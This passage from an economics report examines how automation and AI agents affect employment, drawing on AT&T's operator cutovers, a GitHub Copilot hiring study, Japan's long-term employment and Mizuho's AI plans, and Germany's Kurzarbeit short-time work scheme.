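The Dutch and German results conflict less than they seem to, because the study of German regions measures predicted exposure over 20 years, while the Dutch study covers a firm's own decision to automate and the five years after it. Deng and colleagues studied German plants around the time of their first robot purchase and also found more departures among older workers and more turnover among low-skilled workers. Dismissal law probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the Netherlands restricts dismissals too.

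### AT&T's telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T employed more people than any other American company, and about half of its workers were operators, almost all of them young women. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most of this work with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Preparation took two to three years in each city, and the change itself, called a cutover, took a few minutes.

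Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated the cutovers from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper reports. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a cutover. To follow the women who already had these jobs, they had to find them in the census ten years later, often under a married name. Using user-built family trees on a genealogy website, they traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930, about one in six, and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They weighted the sample to make it more representative and compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood.

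Operators in cities with a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. A few younger women moved to other telephone industry jobs or ran switchboards for other employers, but these moves accounted for a small fraction of the lost jobs. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Those who kept working were 11 points more likely to have changed careers, and about one in ten ended up in a lower-paying occupation because of the cutover.

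Redeployment did so little because, in the terms of the no-layoff condition, *s* was large and *m* was small. Operators were about half of AT&T's staff, so the company had only about one other job for each operator's job. Many of those other jobs were for technicians, who were mostly men. Calls that still needed a person, such as long-distance and emergency calls, required fewer, more experienced operators.

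AT&T needed operators at the switchboards until the day the wires were cut, so it could not shrink the workforce beforehand by leaving posts empty. Turnover was otherwise high enough to absorb much of the loss, since internal AT&T memos put it at up to 40% a year. At 40%, with no replacements, 64% of operators would have left after two years and 78% after three, about as many as the cutovers eliminated. High turnover made the job easy for the company to eliminate, but it did not help the minority of women who wanted a career as operators, and they probably lost the most.

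Younger women who had not yet started work fared better. Secretarial and restaurant work grew in the same cities, so their employment rate did not fall except where the Great Depression was worst.

### The cost of keeping a worker or replacing her

A comparison of costs accounts for much of the difference between these cases. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example has a vacancy for a fraud investigator. In invented figures, retraining the claims handler for it costs $15,000, including the cost of her slow first months. Laying her off costs $12,000 in severance, and recruiting an outside investigator at the same pay costs another $8,000, so keeping her is $5,000 cheaper.

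If neither law nor contract entitles the handler to severance, hiring the outsider costs only $8,000, which is $7,000 less than keeping her. The handler may still be the better choice because she knows the insurer's policies and staff. If that knowledge makes her worth $1 an hour more than the outsider, and she works 1,800 hours a year, the insurer recovers the $7,000 in just under four years.

Battisti and colleagues attribute reorganization pushing out workers over 55 to the shorter time firms have to recover the cost of retraining them. Waiting four years is reasonable for a claims handler of 35 but not for one of 62. A firm with its own instructors can retrain a handler for less than $15,000, which fits their finding on apprentices. High dismissal costs also favor keeping her, which fits the finding on unionized regions. Retraining pays off only if the insurer has a vacancy for her. Small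 firms have few vacancies, which may be why workers at small Dutch firms lost more, and AT&T had few that it would give to operators.

Redeployment also protects an employer against its own mistakes. Suppose the insurer lays off the handler because it expects an AI agent to do her work, and six months later finds that it needs a person after all. It pays $12,000 in severance and $8,000 to recruit a replacement. If the agent did her job properly in the meantime, the insurer still gains, because it saved $32,400 in wages, less the cost of the agent. If the agent's work was useless, the insurer lost output worth $36,000 and ends up $23,600 worse off. If it had moved her to fraud investigation instead, it could have asked her back. The less certain an employer is about what agents can do, the more it benefits from being able to do this.

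### AI coding tools and hiring

The best evidence on AI inside firms concerns programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it, at 5,414 multinational firms. These firms employ 45 million people, including 38% of US programmers. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

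Firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring faster than others, so comparing users with non-users would make the tool look better for jobs than it is. Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the timing of contract reviews. All the firms already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code, and they reviewed that contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed. A new tool needs approval from legal, security and purchasing staff, which is easier to get when they are already meeting. A year after a scheduled review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

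Monthly hiring for technical jobs was 7.6% lower at the reviewed firms. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, that implies 29% fewer technical hires a quarter, or about 39 instead of 55. The number of people leaving did not change, and neither did the total number of technical staff over the first year. The reviews themselves probably did not cause the drop in hiring, because scheduled reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals after it.

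Raymond and Dillon liken this to the German pattern, in which existing employees stay and firms hire fewer newcomers. Hiring fell most for junior software engineers, by roughly 40%. External hires into experienced software engineering jobs fell by about 13%, while the number of insiders who moved into them stayed the same. Employees kept their jobs mainly because the firms needed fewer new employees, not because the firms moved more displaced programmers into other work.

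The shock was also small. Firms made 16 fewer hires a quarter, or 64 a year, which is 0.8% of the average firm's 8,000 employees. Even at the largest US workplaces, roughly 8% of employees quit each year, so employers could cut several times that many posts without laying anyone off. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what these firms would do if agents removed 10% of posts in a year. The data end in June 2025, and until then Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions while a programmer did the rest.

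Broader studies point the same way but are weaker evidence. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no large-scale fall in headcount among the biggest US listed companies through 2025, though it does not separate AI's effect from other influences on staffing. French research cited by Levy Yeyati found that firms adopting AI increased employment on average, but results depended on how they used it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds that early use of generative AI had no detectable effect on the tasks workers reported doing. If people's tasks have hardly changed, few would have needed a new job yet.

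Employers' own accounts deserve more caution. In the New York Fed survey, firms reported mainly retraining workers, but the survey did not follow those workers afterward. Staffing and outplacement firms also publish surveys on layoffs and retraining, but they have a commercial interest in the results because they sell recruitment services and help for dismissed workers.

A company may accurately report how many people it has redeployed but leave out most of the adjustment. The base-case firm could truthfully report 160 moves a year and no layoffs while it cut 320 posts. To check such a claim, a reader would need the company's headcount, hires and departures for the same years, preferably by department, and data on whether the people who moved were still there a year or two later.

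## Has Japan's long-term employment softened automation?

Large Japanese companies have avoided layoffs by custom for more than half a century, and over the same period Japan became one of the world's heaviest users of industrial robots. Employees covered by this custom mostly kept their jobs. It is hard to tell how much the custom protected them, because Japan has also been short of workers and, more recently, slow to adopt AI.

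### How the system works

Most large Japanese employers recruit once a year from students about to graduate, and hire them into the company rather than into a particular job. The contract usually doesn't specify the work or the location. The personnel department at an insurer might start a recruit in a branch, then move them to claims after three years and to accounting after another four.

Japanese companies mostly base pay on the employee, whereas the American plants that Doeringer and Piore described based it on the job. Japanese employees rise through grades that depend on length of service and the company's view of their ability, and they keep their grade when they move to another job within the company. An insurer can therefore move a claims handler to fraud investigation without cutting her pay, so she has less reason to resist. If her work is worth less in the new job, the insurer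 bears the loss.

Pay that rises with seniority also makes older employees expensive. Suppose an employee's work is worth ¥6 million a year throughout his career, and he earns ¥4 million at 25 and ¥8 million at 55. A company that no longer needs the work saves twice as much if a 55-year-old leaves as it does if a 25-year-old leaves. The older employee loses the high-paid years that would have made up for his low-paid ones.

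A company with no suitable post for an employee can send him to a subsidiary or supplier, a practice called *shukko*. An employee on loan keeps his contract with the parent company, which often makes up the difference if the affiliate pays less. In a permanent transfer he signs a new contract with the affiliate, and the parent needs his consent. Large companies have long used both for employees in their fifties. *Shukko* lets a firm absorb more workers by using openings across its corporate group, but it can take posts from the affiliate's own staff.

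Regular employees have contracts without an end date. A company may set a retirement age of 60 or above, but it must offer work until 65, usually on yearly contracts at lower pay.

Before retirement, dismissal is difficult. The Labor Contracts Act voids any dismissal that lacks objectively reasonable grounds or that society would not regard as appropriate. For economic dismissals, courts have developed four tests since the 1970s:

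- The company needed to cut staff.
- It tried to avoid dismissals, for example through transfers, less overtime, a hiring freeze or voluntary retirement.
- It chose whom to dismiss by reasonable criteria.
- It explained the cuts to the union or the employees and consulted them.

Courts used to require all four, but many now weigh them together, so a strong case on one can partly make up for a weak case on another. A profitable company that is still hiring would struggle to show that it needed to cut staff and had tried everything else, even if software had taken over the employee's work.

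Employers have a duty to look for another post for workers, along with a wide power to transfer them. The Supreme Court limited that power in April 2024, in the case of a technician who had spent about 18 years adapting equipment for disabled people at a welfare organization in Shiga. Demand for his work had dwindled, and his employer moved him to general affairs. The court held that an employer cannot order such a move without the employee's consent if they had agreed to limit the employee to a particular kind of work. Some large companies are now moving toward contracts and pay based on defined jobs, which may make it harder for them to redeploy people.

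The government also helps pay for idle workers. A company that suspends work for its own business reasons must pay its employees at least 60% of their average wage. The employment adjustment subsidy, which dates from 1975 and is Japan's closest equivalent to a short-time work scheme, refunds part of that cost. It normally covers half for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones, for a limited number of days. It also supports training and some loans of workers to other companies (*shukko*). Companies ordinarily qualify only if their business has shrunk, so one that automates while its sales hold up usually gets no subsidy.

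All this applies to regular employees. According to the government's Labour Force Survey, 36.8% of employees other than company executives were non-regular in 2024, or about 21 million people on part-time, fixed-term, agency and similar terms. An employer can shed many of them by letting their contracts run out, although when a contract has been renewed repeatedly, courts sometimes require more than its expiry. Regular employees at small firms have the same legal rights as those at large firms, but their employers have fewer departments and affiliates to move them to.

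### How far long-term employment has lasted

Japan's economy stagnated after its asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, and many observers expected long-term employment to disappear. Kambayashi and Kato (2017), in *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years*, tested this with large government household surveys in Japan and the United States. They estimated how many core employees, meaning people aged 30 to 44 with at least five years at their employer, were still there ten years later.

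In Japan, the share of core employees who stayed with their employer for another ten years held at around 70% through the stagnation. In the United States it fell from over 50% to under 40%, even though the economy grew strongly for much of the period. Japanese companies kept their commitment to core employees and adjusted through young workers and mid-career hires, who did less well.

The same stability means little attrition. If 70% of a group are still there after ten years, about 3.5% leave each year, and if 40% are still there, about 8.8% do. In the illustrative firm from earlier, removing 1,000 of 2,000 posts through attrition would take 7.1 years at the Japanese rate and 2.8 at the American one. This exaggerates the difference between whole companies, since core employees leave less often than younger and older staff.

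### Robots and jobs from 1978 to 2017

The best evidence on machines comes from *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024), which uses the Japan Robot Association's shipment records. These show which industry bought the robots, what the robots were for, and what they cost, which made it possible to separate the effect of robots from the effect of a booming industry. For example, prices of welding robots fell relative to those of assembly robots. Carmakers do a lot of welding and electrical manufacturers do a lot of assembly, so robots became cheaper for carmakers for reasons unrelated to car sales.

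Japanese industries whose robot prices fell more bought more robots and employed more people. A comparison of local labor markets also found that one additional robot per thousand workers raised employment by about 2.2%. Dauth and colleagues, by contrast, found that robots in Germany cut manufacturing jobs and barely changed total employment.

Timing may be part of the reason. Japanese factories bought many of their robots in the 1980s, when their exports were growing fast and a cheaper car could win a large foreign market. Under those conditions, factories could add both robots and workers, and few companies had to choose between layoffs and redeployment. The study counts jobs in industries and regions, so it doesn't show whether a particular welder kept his job, what he did afterward, or what would have happened without long-term employment. It does show that companies could maintain long-term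 employment while investing heavily in robots, at least while sales were growing.

### Mizuho's shrinking back office

Bank work is closer to what AI agents can do. Mizuho, Japan's third-largest bank, announced in November 2017 that it would eliminate 19,000 posts in about ten years, roughly a quarter of its workforce (The Japan Times, 2017). The workforce of around 79,000 included staff overseas (Millennium Post, *Japan bank Mizuho says it will slash 19,000 jobs*, 2017), and the cut covered both full- and part-time positions (CFO).

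Yasuhiro Sato, then Mizuho's chief executive, told investors that the bank would cut 8,000 posts by fiscal 2021 and 14,000 by fiscal 2024, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Mizuho Financial Group Inc (MFG) 2018 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He stressed that the bank would reduce its staff, not just reshuffle them. The cuts would fall mainly on management-track generalists in the head office and back office, while more people would move into customer-facing jobs.

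Technology was only part of the motive. Interest rates were negative, large companies were borrowing less, and costs had passed 70% of income. Sato expected that automating routine computer work with software would save 300,000 hours in fiscal 2017, equal to the work of 150 people, or under 1% of the planned cut.

The reduction was slow enough to achieve through attrition, since losing 19,000 people over ten years means losing 1,900 a year. At the 6.6% departure rate that the labor ministry reported for Japanese finance in 2025, even a staff of 60,000 would lose about 4,000 people a year. On those assumptions, the bank could meet its target and still hire about 2,000 people a year.

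According to FStech's *Mizuho to replace 5,000 administrative roles with AI*, the bank announced in late February 2026 that it would use AI to replace work equal to 5,000 administrative posts over ten years. That is about a third of its 15,000 clerical positions in Japan. AI would take over much of the document checking and data entry for account openings and remittances. Mizuho plans to spend up to ¥100 billion (about $640 million) on AI over three years and to retrain the affected staff for work such as selling investment products.

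Mizuho said its plan "is not a headcount reduction", according to The Star's *Mizuho plans to replace 5,000 clerical jobs with AI in 10 years* (2026). But the newspaper Yomiuri, which broke the story, reported that the clerical cut would come from natural attrition and reduced hiring as well as redeployment. Both can be true if sales and other departments grow by as much as the back office shrinks. Otherwise, the bank will employ fewer people without having laid anyone off.

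FStech also reports that Mizuho had already cut about 10,000 administrative posts in the decade to fiscal 2025. That is 1,000 a year, twice the 500 a year in the AI plan. Because the back office is now smaller, the rates are closer in percentage terms, at roughly 5% a year before and 4% under the plan. By either measure, Mizuho does not expect AI to shrink the back office faster than older software did. At a 6.6% departure rate, nearly 1,000 clerical staff would leave in the first year, more than the 500 posts the plan requires it to cut.

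So the plan is not yet much of a test of the no-layoff custom. It would be a stronger test if agents could take over the same work in two years instead of ten. The bank would have to remove 2,500 posts a year, and attrition would cover fewer than 1,000. It would need to find new jobs for more than 1,500 clerks a year, keep them on with little to do, or install the agents more slowly.

The agents are at an early stage. By the end of June 2026 the bank had listed about 3,000 kinds of agent, some still in trials, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *「Dify」を導入した〈みずほ〉の変革 業務部門主導のAIエージェントづくりをめざす* (2026), an advertising feature. Users of one agent, which helps staff choose publicly supported loans for business customers, estimated that it saved them 41.8% of their working time on average. Far fewer agents are in active development. A 60-person laboratory is building about 45 AI agent products, according to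 DeveloperZine's *約3000のAIエージェント、業務部門への100名規模のアサイン*.

In October 2026 the bank changed its plans again. It will select sales and clerical employees and retrain them to develop AI, and it wants several thousand of them within ten years, out of a staff of 50,000 (오, 2026, *AI가 기업 인력운용도 바꿔"...미즈호FG, 영업·사무직 AI 개발로 전환*). That total is not comparable with the 79,000 of 2017. The bank's plans in February included moving displaced clerks into sales, so the decision to retrain sales staff may mean that it expects AI to reduce the need for some sales work too.

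The bank can afford to adjust its workforce gradually. In *Message from the Group CEO*, chief executive Kihara (2026) told shareholders that it made a record net profit of ¥1.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. He also wrote that AI could replace people in some areas, and he left open how to combine "naturally letting our workforce reduce in size and continuing to hire new employees". He did not mention layoffs as an option, so the bank would probably adjust by hiring fewer people.

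Mizuho now sets salaries by the difficulty and responsibility of the role and promotes people regardless of seniority, according to its *Sustainability Report 2026* (2026). This helps it recruit mid-career specialists. But a clerk who moves to an easier role can no longer count on her old grade to protect her pay, so she may have more to lose from redeployment than clerks did under the old system.

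Like Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Bank has chosen redeployment. It plans to move 30% of its back-office staff to other work as AI takes over routine tasks (髙岡, 2026, *三井住友信託｢バックオフィス人員3割を再配置｣計画の全貌…AIによる抜本的業務プロセス変革を託された異端児の素顔*). These are plans, and neither bank has yet shown where the clerks ended up.

### What Japanese workers report about AI

Surveys by the OECD and by JILPT, a Japanese public labor research institute, allow a rough comparison between Japan and other countries. In early 2022, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, including the United States and Germany. In mid-2024, JILPT asked 22,000 Japanese workers in all sectors many of the same questions. Only 8.4% of the Japanese workers used AI in their jobs, according to the OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace*.

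The table combines those results with figures from the OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs*.

| | Finance, Japan | Finance, seven other countries | Manufacturing, Japan | Manufacturing, seven other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer uses AI | 26.5% | 60.4% | 14.5% | 44.1% |
| Of these workers, know someone at their company who lost a job because of AI | 12.9% | 20.4% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
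| Of AI users, worry about losing their own job to AI within ten years | 73.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The OECD concludes that workers at AI-using companies in Japan are less likely to know a colleague who lost a job to AI. This is true in finance, but there is no gap in manufacturing.

The question about colleagues is also a rough measure. Employees of large companies know of more people, so one dismissal can produce many "yes" answers. The answers also leave out employees who changed jobs within the company, such as a clerk who moved to sales, and applicants the company never hired.

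The greater worry may partly reflect the two years between the surveys. The OECD finished its interviews before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Japanese workers were surveyed when generative AI was already well known. The OECD also suggests that Japanese workers at companies that use AI worry more because they expect its use to grow a lot and may know the technology less well. Despite long-term employment, most of them are not convinced that their own jobs are safe. Among low-income and non-regular workers who use AI, more expect it to destroy jobs than to create them, although they also report that it improves their work.

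### The employment system, labor shortage or late adoption?

Japan's slower adoption of AI explains much of the difference. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives an estimate of the share of all workers in a sector who know of a job lost to AI at their own company. In finance, that share is 3.4% in Japan and 12.3% in the other countries. If Japanese financial companies used AI as widely as those elsewhere, and their workers reported job losses at the same rate as now, the Japanese figure would be 7.8%. By this calculation, low adoption accounts for about half of the gap. Giving Japan the other countries' rate of known job losses first, and then their adoption rate, raises that share to more than three quarters. In manufacturing, where the figures are 2.2% and 6.5%, low adoption accounts for the entire gap.

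The rest of the gap in finance is consistent with long-term employment softening automation. Banks hire generalists, rotate them and have many branches and affiliates to send them to. But large Japanese manufacturers do the same, and their workers report as many job losses as workers abroad do. Perhaps manufacturers let more non-regular workers go, which the custom of long-term employment permits, though the survey data can't confirm or rule this out.

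The employment system may also be a reason for the late adoption. The OECD notes that Japanese employers have tended to give physical and repetitive tasks to non-regular workers instead of automating them. A company has less need for a machine if it can hire cheap workers who are easy to let go. Companies themselves mostly blame a shortage of people who understand both AI and the workplace. The section *Do these arrangements slow the adoption of AI?* compares countries.

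Employers who are short of workers have a reason to keep staff, whether or not long-term employment is the custom. Among Japanese workers at companies that use AI, 16.7% of those who reported a staff shortage knew someone who had lost a job to AI, compared with 20.3% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction but modest. Workers used AI more at companies with moderate shortages than at adequately staffed ones, but this was not true at companies with severe shortages, so severe shortages do not seem to push companies toward AI. The OECD points out that AI may itself have eased some shortages, so cause and effect could run both ways.

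Japan is not short of the workers whom AI is likely to displace. The economy ministry estimated in March 2026 that by 2040 there would be 4.37 million more clerical workers than jobs for them (野石, 2026, *2040年、事務職は437万人余り、AI人材は339万人足りない*). It also expects shortages of 3.39 million people who can put AI and robots to use and 2.6 million workers in production and other hands-on jobs. Across all occupations, the supply of workers would nearly match demand, with total employment falling from about 67 million in 2022 to 63 million in 2040.

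Distance makes it harder to redeploy people between those groups. The ministry expects a surplus of 1.93 million workers in Tokyo and its three neighboring prefectures and a shortage of 530,000 in the northeastern region of Tohoku. A bank with branches nationwide can order a generalist to relocate, but it has no factory or nursing home jobs to offer. If generative AI and robots advance faster than in the main estimate, demand for clerical workers could fall from 10.4 million to 6.8 million.

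Some of the three explanations are therefore better guides to the future than others. Late adoption protects workers only until companies catch up. The labor shortage will last because the population is aging, but it may do little for clerks. Only the employment system directly helps a displaced clerk get another job at the same company, and profitable companies have begun to get around it.

### Paying older employees to leave

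An employee who accepts an offer to resign has not been dismissed, so the four tests do not apply. A company typically adds a lump sum to the retirement allowance and invites everyone above a certain age to apply. If managers put too much pressure on someone to accept, a court may award damages.

Loss-making companies in Japan have invited employees to leave for decades, and profitable ones now do so too. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Mitsubishi Electric invited employees aged 53 or older, a quarter of its workforce, to leave, and 2,378 applied (*More Profit-Making Companies Cutting Jobs in Japan*, Adnkronos, 2026, reprinted from Jiji Press). The company expected about 4,700 departures, including those at affiliates, in a year of record profit. Panasonic expected about 12,000 people to leave its group, and the medical equipment maker Olympus planned to cut around 2,000 jobs. Both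 expected to make a profit.

In 2025, 43 listed companies made such offers, and about 70% of them were profitable. The 43 were only about 1% of Japan's listed companies, but some were very large.

Mitsubishi Electric said it wanted to promote younger people and build up its digital services, which required different skills, and did not cite AI. But buyouts would work just as well for a company that replaced older clerks with AI agents. The incentive would also be the same, because seniority pay makes people in their fifties the most expensive to keep, and retraining them has little time to pay off, as in the German firms that Battisti and colleagues studied. According to Jiji Press, older workers who take buyouts often struggle to find the work they want, even though the job market for them has become more active.

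### Fewer graduates and employees with little to do

Employers can also reduce their workforce by hiring fewer graduates. They did so after the bubble burst, and many people who graduated between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s ended up in non-regular work. Large companies mostly recruit straight from university, so people who weren't hired when they graduated had few later chances to join one.

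There is little firm evidence so far that AI has caused a similar drop. Mizuho's plan includes reduced hiring, but the reports do not separate graduates from other hires. In case studies of finance and manufacturing firms in eight countries, the OECD found that companies often slowed hiring instead of cutting jobs, partly in case the AI did not work as hoped. In Japan, humanities and social science graduates would be the most exposed, since they traditionally fill generalist office jobs. The economy ministry expects a surplus of 760,000 of these graduates by 2040 and a shortage of 1.24 million science and engineering graduates.

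A company that doesn't find an employee new work or persuade him to leave may keep him anyway. The Japanese call such employees *madogiwa-zoku*, "the tribe by the window", after the desks where companies used to seat managers without duties. In its 2009 economic white paper, the Cabinet Office estimated that, at the worst of the financial crisis, companies employed about 6 million more people than their output required.

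Most of that work came back, but a company that kept an employee whose work AI had taken over would pay his wages until he retired. Some employers have tried to get unwanted employees to leave sooner. Around 2013 the Japanese press reported that large electronics companies had moved such employees into departments where their main task was to look for another job. These departments were soon nicknamed *oidashi-beya*, or "expulsion rooms".

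## Can short-time work protect jobs that will not come back?

Short-time work has kept many people out of unemployment in deep but brief recessions. The case for using it when tasks disappear is much weaker. Nearly all the research covers the recessions of 2009 to 2021, before employers had AI agents. Japan's employment adjustment subsidy mostly excludes companies that automate while their sales hold up. Germany's short-time work program, Kurzarbeit, similarly pays for hours that a firm expects to need again, and Germany has separate, much smaller programs for work that has gone for good.

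### The rules of Kurzarbeit

The scheme is meant to keep workers in their jobs and trained staff in their firms, according to the instructions that Germany's Federal Employment Agency gives its offices, Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Fachliche Weisungen Kurzarbeitergeld (Kug)* (2018). The German parliament's research service sets out the current conditions in Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (2026):

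- The loss of work has economic causes, such as a fall in orders, or follows from an unavoidable event, such as a fire.
- It is temporary.
- The firm cannot avoid it. It must first run down its workers' overtime credits, for example.
- In the month concerned, at least a third of the workplace's employees lose more than 10% of their gross pay.
- The employer has not dismissed the workers who receive the money, and they have not signed an agreement to leave.

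An insurer that hands its claims work to AI agents would struggle to meet the second condition, because it does not expect to need the hours again. It might also struggle to meet the third, because it chose the change.

If the workplace has a works council, the employer needs its consent to introduce short-time work, and a conciliation board decides when the two sides cannot agree. The firm then pays its workers the allowance along with their wages and claims the allowance back from the agency, which checks afterward whether the firm met the conditions.

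The allowance is 60% of the net pay a worker loses, or 67% for a worker with a child. Suppose a claims handler without children earns €4,000 a month before tax for 160 hours, and the insurer halves her hours. The net figures in the table are rounded because the exact amounts depend on her tax class.

| Per month | Full hours | Half hours | No hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross wages | €4,000 | €2,000 | €0 |
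| Net wages | €2,600 | €1,500 | €0 |
| Allowance (60% of lost net pay) | €0 | €660 | €1,560 |
| Take-home pay | €2,600 | €2,160 | €1,560 |
| Share of usual take-home pay | 100% | 83% | 60% |

With a child she would receive €737 at half hours and take home 86% of her usual pay.

The insurer saves half her wages, but an employer normally still pays 80% of the social security contributions due on the lost hours, as Aiyar and Dao (2021) explain in *The Effectiveness of Job-Retention Schemes*. If those contributions come to 40% of gross pay, the insurer pays €640 a month, or €8 for each hour the handler does not work. Once it knows the work is not coming back, this cost gives it a reason to move her to another job or end her contract.

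The allowance comes from unemployment insurance. Workers and employers each pay half of the contribution, which is 2.6% of gross pay up to a ceiling.

By law, a workplace can use the scheme for up to 12 months, counted from the first month in which anyone there receives the allowance. After three months without the allowance, the workplace can start again if it still meets the conditions. The government can raise the limit to 24 months when the labor market is in exceptional difficulty. The *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) does so until December 31, 2026. Without a further extension, the limit then returns to 12 months.

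### Jobs saved in recessions

In the second quarter of 2020, the low point of the pandemic recession, employment fell by over 13% in the United States and by 1.4% in Germany, although German output shrank slightly more. Some German employers would have kept their workers without the short-time work subsidy, so the comparison does not measure the subsidy's effect.

Aiyar and Dao estimated the effect of expanding Germany's short-time work scheme during the pandemic by comparing the German states. The states share the same rules, but lockdowns hit some harder because they had more restaurants, shops and similar businesses. The states also differ in the share of workers who pay into social security and so qualify for the allowance. That share should affect how much a state uses the scheme but not how hard the pandemic hit it, which helps separate the scheme's effect from the pandemic's. They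 found that without the expansion, unemployment would have been about 2.9 percentage points higher than the actual 6.2%, and the drop in retail sales would have been 15% larger.

Germany had made the scheme far more generous that year. Firms could qualify with 10% of their employees on short hours, down from a third. The government also paid employers' social security contributions and raised the allowance to 70% of lost net pay from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh.

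Switzerland offers a cleaner comparison from the financial crisis because its cantons decide on applications for short-time work, and some are stricter than others. A Swiss study compared workplaces whose applications were approved with those whose applications were rejected. Without short-time work, the 7,857 workplaces approved in 2009 would have dismissed about 20,600 more people who would have become unemployed by 2012, or two to three per workplace. More than a third of those people would have become long-term unemployed. The scheme prevented these dismissals rather than delaying them, and the savings in unemployment benefits may have covered its cost.

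### Paying for jobs that were safe anyway

Most of the jobs that Germany subsidized through short-time work in 2020 were probably not in danger. *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work* (Kagerl, 2024) matched workplaces that used the scheme with similar ones in the same narrow industry that did not. Employment was 3% to 4% higher at the subsidized workplaces in the year they received the money. The difference soon disappeared after they left the scheme, because they then lost more workers than the comparison workplaces did. Most of the extra departures were voluntary.

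Kagerl calculates that the scheme saved up to 500,000 jobs in 2020, when 8.75 million people were on short-time work at some point. The hours they did not work are a fairer comparison, and add up to 3.7 million full-time jobs for the year. By that measure, the scheme paid for at least seven jobs for each one it saved. It cost about €22.1 billion that year, or at least €44,000 per job saved, though some of that money would otherwise have gone to unemployment benefits.

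Aiyar and Dao's estimate of 2.9 percentage points would be about 1.3 million people, more than twice Kagerl's figure. Part of the gap may come from timing, since they estimate the effect for the worst quarter and he estimates it for the year. He also compares workplaces, so he misses the jobs that survived elsewhere because workers on short time still had money to spend. Even if the scheme saved 1.3 million jobs, most of the subsidized jobs would have survived without it.

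In surveys that Kagerl links to the records, employers rated money as an important reason for using short-time work, but keeping staff who would be hard to replace as an even more important one. Employers with that motive might have kept many of these workers at their own expense.

### What a longer benefit period achieved in 2012

When work does not return, the obvious policy response is to pay the subsidy for longer. Germany did this in December 2012, when it raised the limit from six months to twelve. Firms that had started short-time work in June or later could stay on it for up to a year, while firms that had started slightly earlier had just used up their six months. The two groups were otherwise similar, and neither could have planned for the change because it came at short notice.

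Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, compared workers on either side of that cutoff. A year later, workers at the firms with the longer limit were 0.3 percentage points less likely to be out of work, 2.8 points more likely to be with the same employer, and less likely to have moved to another one, but all three differences could be due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, since the margin of error allows for a reduction in joblessness of up to about two points.

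Over four years, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more at the firms with the longer subsidy. The other firms kept their workers by giving them smaller raises, and they held pay down most where local unemployment was high or the firm was short of cash. Across industries and regions, the groups of firms where pay adjusted most lost the fewest jobs. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the extra six months of subsidy acted mainly as a wage subsidy.

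Departures jump at firms that exhaust their short-time work benefits, but almost all of the increase comes from people who go straight to another employer, even where unemployment is high. *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026) reports that about 6% of firms used short-time work for the maximum period between 2009 and 2018. Firms that stopped earlier regained their lost staff within a year, while those that used the full period kept shrinking.

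Firms that stay on short-time work longest often have a lasting problem, and many of their workers find other jobs when the subsidy ends. But the economy recovered soon after 2012, and German employers were hiring for the rest of the decade. Workers who lose their jobs to AI agents may face a worse market if many firms automate the same work at once.

### Workers who stay where they are less productive

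Short-time work can also keep people at weak firms when stronger ones want to hire them. Cooper, Meyer and Schott (2017), in *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, built a model of the labor market around records of German manufacturing plants and simulated the 2009 recession with and without the scheme. In the simulation without it, unemployment rose by about four percentage points instead of less than one, but output fell less. With the scheme, fewer people were looking for work, so productive plants took longer to fill their vacancies and produced less than they could have.

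The estimate of jobs saved looks too high. Short-time work peaked in May 2009 at about 3.5% of the labor force, so the model implies that nearly all of those workers would otherwise have been unemployed. Kagerl's results for 2020 make that hard to believe. The records did not show which plants used the scheme, so Cooper and colleagues had to infer its effects from changes in working hours.

The finding on output depends on the assumption that all workers are alike. In the model, a machinist who moves to a better plant is just as useful there. In reality, some of her skills may be useful only at her old plant. Aiyar and Dao found mixed evidence when they compared countries after the financial crisis. Heavier use of job-retention schemes was associated with a worsening distribution of labor between industries where labor was already badly distributed, and with an improvement where it was fairly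 well distributed.

### Why the results differ

The favorable Swiss result and the unfavorable German one come from different comparisons. The Swiss study compares firms that had short-time work with firms that did not, during a severe slump. Brinkmann and colleagues compare six months of short-time work with twelve, just before a recovery. The first six months of support could save many jobs even if the next six saved none.

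French research that Kagerl cites found that the gains from short-time work were concentrated in firms that lost a large share of their revenue. Broad access in 2020 helped the government reach these firms quickly, but it also let in firms that could have managed without support.

A third factor is how easily pay can change. A firm that can negotiate smaller raises may be able to keep its workers without a subsidy. In Italy, bargaining is more centralized and wages are more rigid, so a firm in trouble has fewer choices besides cutting hours or jobs. Brinkmann and colleagues think this may explain why short-time work affected employment more in Italy than the extension did in Germany. Kagerl also cites research finding that the schemes do more good in countries with high dismissal costs.

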